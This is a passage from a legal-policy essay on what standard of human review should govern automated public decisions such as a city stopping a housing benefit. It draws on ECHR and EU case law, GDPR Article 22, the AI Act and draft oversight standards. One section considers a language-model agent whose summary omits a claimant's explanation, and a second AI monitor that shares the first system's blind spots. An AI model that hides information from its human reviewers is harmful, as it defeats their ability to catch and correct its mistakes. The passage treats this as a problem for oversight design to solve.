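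In paragraph 58, the Court held that legal certainty freed Belgium from "re-opening legal acts or situations" that predated the judgment. It took into account that many states had long considered such differences permissible and that the law had evolved slowly. It also relied on a 1976 Court of Justice judgment that enforced equal pay for women but limited claims for past pay.

By analogy, if the Strasbourg Court announced a duty of human review in 2031, the city would probably not have to reopen every decision since 2026 in which its software had stopped a benefit. The ruling would help the claimant who brought the case, but it might not help people who had accepted the city's decisions.

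A court that uses evolutive interpretation must also decide when the standard changed. In 1997, British authorities refused to pay Linda Grant, a transgender woman, a state pension at 60. In *Grant v. the United Kingdom* (2006), the Court found that she was a victim only from September 2002, when the authorities refused her again after the *Goodwin* judgment, even though they had treated her the same way for almost five years before that.

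Ms A's lawyer therefore has a practical reason to argue that an old principle applies to new facts, rather than that European standards have risen since 1950. If *Airey* already required remedies to work in practice, the city can hardly claim that its duty is new. Arguing that standards have risen would let the city reply that they had not yet risen far enough when it stopped the benefit.

Authorities may also object that they could not have foreseen the new reading. The objection deserves some sympathy if the city followed a regulator's guidance, but less if it automated early, because pioneers had already been warned in *Marper* that they bear special responsibility. The objection is strongest when it protects someone other than the authority. Suppose that software granted a building permit, the owner built the house, and a court later held that an official should have considered a neighbour's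 objections. Cancelling the permit would punish the owner for a procedure he did not control.

When the EU Court of Justice interprets a provision, its interpretation normally applies from the date the provision took effect. The Court limits this retroactive effect only in exceptional cases. It set no such limit in *SCHUFA*, so its interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR in principle applies from May 2018. However, many old decisions can no longer be challenged because national appeal deadlines have passed.

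### Getting a ruling sooner

Claimants can sometimes challenge a legal regime without waiting for a decision against them. Roman Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a Russian publishing company, complained that mobile operators had to install equipment that gave the security services direct access to calls. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his own calls. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Grand Chamber accepted him as a victim because the secret measures could affect any user and Russia offered no effective remedy. Where national remedies are effective, claimants have to show that their own situation puts them at risk.

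This approach could help people who suspect that an authority has secretly given them a risk score. Ms A needs it less because she knows about the decision to stop her benefit, and the Court generally refuses to review laws in the abstract. The procedure was also slow. Zakharov applied in October 2006 and waited more than nine years for a judgment. But his case did not depend on which equipment the security services used in 2006, so later upgrades could not make it irrelevant.

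Interim measures can take effect within days, but they only preserve the existing situation and do not settle what the law means. The Strasbourg Court grants them only when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, usually in deportation cases. In 2025 it made 2,701 decisions on such requests. It granted 222 and dismissed 495, and the rest were outside the scope of the rule. Someone who could be removed to a dangerous country because of an automated decision might succeed. Ms A probably would not, unless she was about to lose her home. A national court may be able to help her more easily.

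Since 2018, Protocol No. 16 has allowed the highest courts of ratifying states to ask the Strasbourg Court for an advisory opinion on a question of principle in a pending case. The Court answered the first request, from France's Court of Cassation about surrogacy, in about six months. A supreme court could ask whether an official's confirmation counts as an effective remedy. The opinion would not bind that court, and Ms A could not insist that it request one. Her case might also take years to reach a court that is allowed to ask.

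Pilot judgments help when many people have the same problem. The Court identifies the structural cause, tells the state to correct it and may suspend similar applications in the meantime. If one program had wrongly stopped 5,000 benefits, a single judgment could prompt a remedy for everyone. But the first claimant would still wait just as long. And if the city had updated the program every few months, the 5,000 cases might not raise the same issue.

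For claims under EU law, a preliminary reference to the Court of Justice is often the best route. Any national court can make one, and the Wiesbaden court in *SCHUFA* was a court of first instance, so Ms A might get an authoritative answer without first losing at every level. That answer would bind courts throughout the EU. But the Court of Justice cannot rule on the 1950 Convention this way, and it relies on the national court's account of the facts. If the city changes its software after the reference, the answer may concern a system that existed two years earlier.

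Courts could also use software to work faster. In Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025), Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer support tools that digitise files, check simple admissibility rules and group repetitive complaints. They reject tools that predict whether a state has violated a treaty. Because these learn from past judgments, they tend to reproduce past outcomes, which conflicts with evolutive interpretation. A program trained on the cases before *Goodwin* would have learned from four rulings in the United Kingdom's favour. Automating routine work might shorten Ms A's wait, but a prediction of her own case would be least reliable where she asked the Court to do something new.

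### Can a court rule too early?

A quick judgment may rest on a poor understanding of the technology. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court held that tapping telephone wires was not a search under the Constitution, partly because the agents had not entered anyone's property. The court kept this approach until *Katz v. United States* in 1967. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), about a police officer's pager messages, the court warned that judges risk mistakes if they say too much about a new technology before its role in society is clear.

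British and European judges disagreed in *Marper* about whether to consider possible future misuse of DNA samples. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading judgment in the House of Lords, thought it was irrelevant to the samples' current use and that courts could respond to scientific advances when the need arose. The Strasbourg Court took the future risks into account at once. Lord Steyn's approach would be more attractive if courts could respond quickly, but S., one of the applicants, waited almost eight years for a ruling on what the police had done to him.

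The delay did give the Strasbourg judges better evidence. By September 2005, Britain's DNA database held about 181,000 profiles that the police would previously have had to destroy, and 8,251 of them had been linked to crime scenes. The government argued that keeping the profiles had proved indispensable. The Court examined the government's examples and noted that most involved matches with evidence from earlier crimes, matches the police could have found without keeping the profiles indefinitely. Judges ruling in 2001 could not have tested the argument this way. A court that rules soon after a city introduces an automated system will likewise have few reliable error rates.

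Narrow holdings are a reasonable compromise, but they are more useful when a court limits which people they cover than when it limits which technology they cover. In *Marper*, the Court considered only people who had been suspected but not convicted of crimes, and did not rule on the use of DNA databases in general. Its objection to indiscriminate and indefinite retention did not depend on a particular laboratory technique, so the police could not avoid it by adopting a new one. A judgment limited to the equipment used in 2001 would have been just as cautious but much less useful.

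Guyomar seems to favour deciding case by case. In September 2026, he told the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that the Court applies "judicial pragmatism" by reading the Convention in the specific context of each case (European Court of Human Rights, *PACE’s Autumn Session*, 2026). At a conference on digital justice on 20 November, he said the Convention must stay faithful to its foundations and attentive to a changing world. He wanted judicial safeguards to keep "the human being always at the centre of attention" (European Court of Human Rights, *President delivers closing remarks at conference on digital justice and fundamental rights*, 2026). A lawyer could cite the last remark in support of human review, but it is equally consistent with a rule that lets software decide and gives people a strong right to contest the result.

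The Strasbourg Court has a particular reason for caution, because governments cannot reverse its reading of the Convention without amending the treaty. But wrongly refusing a claim can also have lasting effects. If the Court held too early that software without human review satisfies Article 13, authorities across 46 states could design their systems around that judgment. Claimants would then have to persuade the Court to depart from its own precedent, as Goodwin did.

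## What standard of human review could outlast a change of technology?

A court that needs years to rule can still help later claimants if its standard applies to whatever software the authority is using by then. Whether it does depends on the wording. The court could prescribe a step, such as having an official reconsider the file. It could instead set a functional standard, which states what review must achieve but not how. For example, the standard could require that review be able to find and correct a mistake in the individual case. The court could also require the authority to prove that its reviews work, or require more thorough review where a person has more to lose.

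### Four ways to word the requirement

A rule that an official must reconsider every file is the easiest to understand. The city knows what to do, and a judge can check whether it did. The staff time required is also predictable, though it rises with the number of cases, not the number of mistakes. In an office that decides 6,000 cases a week, each extra minute per file adds 100 hours of work a week, whether the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases or in almost none.

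Such a rule is easy to evade. Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, argues that any formal human participation takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, so a requirement meant to protect people "operates as an exemption". This overstates the present law, since the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined whether Uber's human reviews were substantive, and the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that an automated decision had been made before any bank employee became involved. But the argument fairly describes what an authority can get away with until someone sues.

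The rule also becomes less effective as technology changes, because it works only if a person can read the file in the time available. An AI agent may leave a log of several hundred steps, and an official who just scrolls through it has arguably reconsidered the file. Prescribed steps work better for a narrow task that stays the same, such as comparing two faces. The AI Act requires two people to check a face match separately.

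The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) comes close to a functional standard by defining oversight as effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". That would be too strict as a legal test for an individual case, because an official who carefully confirms a correct decision has no impact on the outcome. A court should ask whether the official could have found a mistake if there had been one. Baum and Laux similarly argue that supervisors who watch a system and rightly leave it alone are valuable partly because they would have stopped a bad result.

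A functional standard gives the city less certainty, since nobody can say in advance exactly how much review is enough. But it lets the city choose the cheapest method that works, though a click on "confirm" will not satisfy it. It should also last longer than a prescribed step because it doesn't mention files, scores or models. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the drafters of the Framework Convention on AI wanted a similarly durable definition of an AI system, precise enough to give legal certainty and abstract enough to survive later technology. Yet their definition leaves out simpler programs with human-written rules, which can stop a benefit just as easily. A standard that describes the review and not the technology avoids this gap.

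Placing the burden of proof on the city addresses a different problem, which is that Ms A cannot see how its officials work. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal placed this burden on Uber. Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR also support it more generally, because they require a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The EDPS recommends that an organisation presume a system decides by itself when people rely heavily on the system's recommendations. This is practical advice, but a court could turn the presumption into a rule of evidence.

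Reliable proof requires a large test, however. Suppose the city plants 20 known errors among its files and the officials find 16. Their true success rate could be anywhere between about 58 and 92 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), so the test cannot distinguish good reviewers from mediocre ones. If they find 160 of 200 planted errors, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 percent. But a small town may not be able to prepare 200 false files, and it would have to repeat the test after every major update. An authority could also evade the duty by planting errors that are easy to spot. Even results from a fair test describe the office as a whole, so they cannot prove that anyone looked properly at Ms A's file.

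Tying the level of review to the stakes has the advantage that the stakes change little when the software does. Losing rent money is equally serious whether a fixed rule or an AI agent caused it. This approach also saves money, because officials can concentrate on the most harmful decisions. Canada's federal directive works this way, and the AI Act does so more roughly, with a separate class of high-risk uses. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so an authority could not take a system out of that class by adding a reviewer.

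But an authority that grades its own systems has a reason to understate the stakes, and some cases are hard to grade. Losing 80 euros a month may inconvenience one claimant but cause another to lose her flat. A scale also determines only how much review a person gets, so a court would still have to define review.

A court can combine these approaches. The functional standard would define what human review must do, and the authority would have to prove that it met the standard. The stakes would determine how thorough and how early the review must be. Guidance could offer prescribed steps as examples, which an authority may follow or replace with equally effective ones.

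### A test built from existing law

A court could assemble such a standard from existing law, although no single text or judgment contains one. Human review would be adequate if a person with the power to change the result examined the individual case, had the information and independent evidence needed to find a mistake, considered what the affected person said, and finished before the decision did serious harm. The authority would have to be able to show all this from its records.

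| Element | What the authority must ensure | Main legal sources | Limits of the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A human carries out the review | "Human intervention" in the GDPR and its British version; *SCHUFA*, where a statute authorises automation | The Convention does not mention a human |
| Power | She can change the result, and her colleagues have to respect her finding | *Ligue des droits humains*; Italy's principle of non-exclusivity | Passenger data; one country's law |
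| Information | She knows which data the system used and what led to the result | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; *Feldbrugge* | Both protect the affected person, so a reviewer's need to know is an inference |
| Independent evidence | She can compare the result with something the system did not produce | *Chevrol*; *Yalçınkaya*; Article 13 of the Convention | Both judgments concern what courts must do, not officials |
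| Hearing | She considers the claimant's own account and responds to it | Article 22(3) of the GDPR; *Ali*; *British Oxygen* | *British Oxygen* applies only where the authority has discretion |
| Time | She has enough time for the case and acts before serious harm | *Ligue des droits humains* on staff; *De Souza Ribeiro* on haste | No fixed minimum |
| Record | The authority can prove all of the above | Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR; the Uber appeal judgment | The Convention leaves rules of evidence mainly to national law |

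National law can add support, especially for the information element. Ferrari Zumbini reports that people in the United Kingdom have a right to understand the factual and legal grounds of a decision even when an automated system made it.

Requiring independent evidence has the weakest legal basis, although the experiments on reviewers suggest that such evidence matters most. A judge could defend the requirement as part of what "solely" means in Article 22. Popescu Ljungholm endorses the legal scholar Claudio Sarra's proposal to read the article that way, so that a decision would fall outside it only if the human review was substantively independent of the algorithm's output.

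A national court that applies the GDPR could adopt most of the test by interpretation. The Strasbourg Court could derive much of it from Articles 6, 8 and 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but would find it harder to explain why the reviewer has to be a person.

### Ms A's benefit under four systems

Suppose the city's program applies a fixed rule that stops a housing benefit whenever the population register shows a second adult at the address and the claimant has not declared one. The register still lists Ms A's brother at her address because he never deregistered when he moved to Portugal. An official can see which rule applied and which entry triggered it, then telephone Ms A and ask for her brother's Portuguese rental contract. This ordinary office work satisfies every element of the test, which a court could have applied in the same way forty years ago.

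A mistake in the program's rule would be harder to find. If the statute reduces the benefit only for couples, the programmers were wrong to write "second adult". An official who only checks the facts against the program's rule would approve the wrong reduction for everyone who lives with an adult sibling. To catch the mistake, she has to compare the program with the statute, and to correct it, she needs the power to depart from the program.

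Her employer must also want her to use that power. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, according to the EDPS, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, partly because management set targets for the number issued. If the official finds the mistake in the rule, Ms A gets her money back. But the test concerns one case at a time, so it does not cover the other claimants the rule has harmed. Finding and repaying them is a task for oversight of the whole system.

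Now suppose the city replaces the rule with a learned fraud score, and Ms A scores 0.8. The official needs the same power, time and records as before, but what counts as a mistake changes. Even a well-calibrated score can lead to the wrong conclusion about Ms A, and recalculating it would not reveal the error. The official has to treat the score as a reason to investigate, then decide from other evidence whether Ms A has a partner.

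An explanation of the score helps the official know where to look, but it can mislead her. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, some of them with recommendations from a machine-learning tool. When the tool was wrong and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. A court should therefore not accept an explanation in place of independent evidence.

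The test does not specify how certain the official must be before she confirms the stop. If the registers are inconclusive and Ms A's account is plausible, the outcome depends on who has to prove that the partner exists, which is a matter for national benefit law.

A language model agent changes more, because the system also produces the file. The agent chooses which registers to query, writes to Ms A, summarises her answer, decides and drafts the reasons. If its summary omits her explanation that her sister stayed for two months, an official who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission.

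To have adequate information, the official now needs the original letters and register entries, and a log of what the agent consulted. To hear Ms A, she has to read or listen to Ms A's own words. The record must also identify the version of the model, because the supplier may have changed it since. Running the agent again is a poor check because it may give a different answer, which would show that the result is unstable but not which answer is right.

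It may be impossible to find out why the agent reached its conclusion, even if it drafts reasons. The official can avoid this problem by deciding afresh from the original evidence. That would satisfy the test but remove much of the saving the city bought the agent to achieve.

The agent could pass only the unclear cases to an official. The EDPS recommends this for welfare systems, for example when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. But it also warns that automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, so some mistakes would be in cases the agent classified as clear.

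Baum and Laux suggest that agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to correct them as they go, so people may have to set limits in advance. The city could, for instance, bar the agent from stopping any benefit until the claimant has replied. On their account, such limits shape the process rather than any particular decision. They could make mistakes rarer, but they could not replace review of Ms A's case. The test leaves open how much of a long log the official has to read, and what should happen if the agent is right more often than the official.

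In the last variation, the official relies on a second AI, which reads the agent's file and marks anything suspicious. This could help her a great deal if the two programs make different mistakes. Suppose the agent gets 300 of 6,000 cases wrong. If the second AI misses one in ten of those, 30 remain. But if both programs use the same underlying model or the same faulty register, they will tend to miss the same things. If the second AI misses six in ten, 180 remain, even if it does well on other tests.

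The official's judgment may depend on the second AI too. She can still disagree with both programs if she reads Ms A's letter and forms a view before consulting the second AI, but probably not if she opens only the passages it has marked. A court could ask whether she was able to find a mistake that both programs had missed, and the city could measure this by planting such mistakes.

Existing law does not specify how different two programs must be before one counts as independent evidence about the other. If the second AI finds most of the mistakes and the official adds almost nothing, error correction is no longer a reason to require her involvement. The remaining reasons are the word "human" in the GDPR and whatever weight a court gives to responsibility and dignity.

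### Who should keep the details up to date?

A general test does not settle details such as what an agent's log must contain or how an office should test its reviewers. The answers go out of date quickly, so someone has to revise them between judgments.

Ministers can make binding rules quickly. In the United Kingdom, a minister can already specify what counts as meaningful human involvement, if Parliament approves. But the same government runs many of the offices that want to automate. A minister under pressure to clear a backlog of benefit claims could declare a two-minute check meaningful, and Ms A would then have to challenge the regulation as well as the decision. The power seems safer when used to add protection, for example by listing cases in which a quick confirmation never counts.

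Wrong guidance from regulators does less damage because it doesn't bind courts. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and on the duties of organisations that use them. The Commission must take account of the state of the art, update the guidelines when it considers this necessary, and pay particular attention to the needs of smaller companies and local public authorities. Local public authorities include Ms A's city, but the article does not mention claimants.

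The guidelines on these requirements are coming slowly. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the Commission's plans for 2026. The Commission first had to explain which systems count as high-risk, and was supposed to do so by 2 February. It released a draft on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. That draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), still referred to guidance on the requirements as future work. It also states that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

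Popescu Ljungholm objects that the data protection authorities' older guidelines on meaningful review lack operational criteria that regulators could enforce against an unwilling organisation. She also wants regulators to have the resources for real technical audits. Her criticism suggests that guidance should set at least a few firm minimums, such as access to the original evidence. These could gain legal weight over time because, according to the Council of Europe's handbook, future Strasbourg cases will depend partly on the European standards that exist when the Court examines them. If most national regulators came to expect reviewers to see the original evidence, Ms A could cite this as common ground.

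Legislatures have the best claim to decide what protection people should have, and a review clause makes them return to the subject. But such clauses can achieve little. Article 97 of the GDPR requires the Commission to evaluate the regulation every four years, yet the wording of Article 22 has not changed since 2016. Under a stronger clause, an authority's permission to automate would expire unless parliament renewed it after seeing error rates and the results of reviews, which would give the city a reason to collect this evidence. The risk is that parliament could miss the deadline for political reasons and interrupt a system that pays thousands of people on time.

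### Technical standards and the objection to them

The most detailed rules on human oversight are likely to come from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that write technical standards, called harmonised standards, at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, the AI Act presumes that high-risk systems conforming to it meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

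The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October. According to DIN's contents list, the draft has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing a result, on reviewing results afterwards, and on cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also covers testing for automation bias, whereas the AI Act requires only that people be able to remain aware of it. The draft could therefore add useful detail to the power and record elements of the candidate test.

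The draft will probably be less useful for the hearing. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the page about it from the British standards body BSI, describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and as not specific to any sector. Such a document is unlikely to settle whether a benefit official has to telephone a claimant.

To make up for lost time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" that lets them skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry ends positively, and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this route for human oversight, the first version may take effect with a gap that a welfare organisation had already found in the draft.

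Critics object to letting private bodies define the content of a right. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards and that the public should know whom the experts work for. The European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that projects are confidential while under way. ETUC also explains that stakeholders can comment at the enquiry stage without belonging to a standards body. But DIN charges at least 105.20 euros for the oversight draft, which few people on housing benefit could easily pay. The Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that an overriding public interest justified access to harmonised standards on toy safety, but that case concerned finished standards,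 not drafts.

The delays also support the critics' case. The legislature postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards weren't ready, so private committees' timetable helped determine when public authorities must start complying. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act too demanding, but she also thinks the amendment only delayed the problem. Unless the standards are ready before December 2027, the legislature may have to decide again whether to postpone the rules.

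The European Commission has described its responsibility in different ways. In January 2025, it called CEN and CENELEC private law bodies and wrote that it was not responsible for the content they produce (European Commission, 2025). In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and assess the final drafts. Seven Commission officials follow the committee on AI, but they do not draft the standards or vote on them. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

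The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more transparent (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She was assessing how the Commission supervises the process, so she did not answer the critics' more basic question of who should define a right.

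Defenders of the system reply that courts still decide what the law requires. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it can interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The presumption of conformity also applies only to the AI Act, not to the GDPR or the 1950 Convention. If Ms A's city bought software with an override button that met the standard but gave officials no time to use it, a judge could still find that she had no effective remedy.

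This reply is right about the law but less convincing in practice. Suppliers may sell many products built to the standard before a judge considers one of them. The city would also cite conformity with the standard as evidence that it had acted responsibly, and a judge without technical training might hesitate to disagree. It makes sense to let standards bodies specify what engineers understand best, such as how a system should record an override or how to test reviewers for automation bias. But engineers have no special knowledge of how long Ms A can go without rent money before someone must listen to her, so parliaments and courts should decide that.
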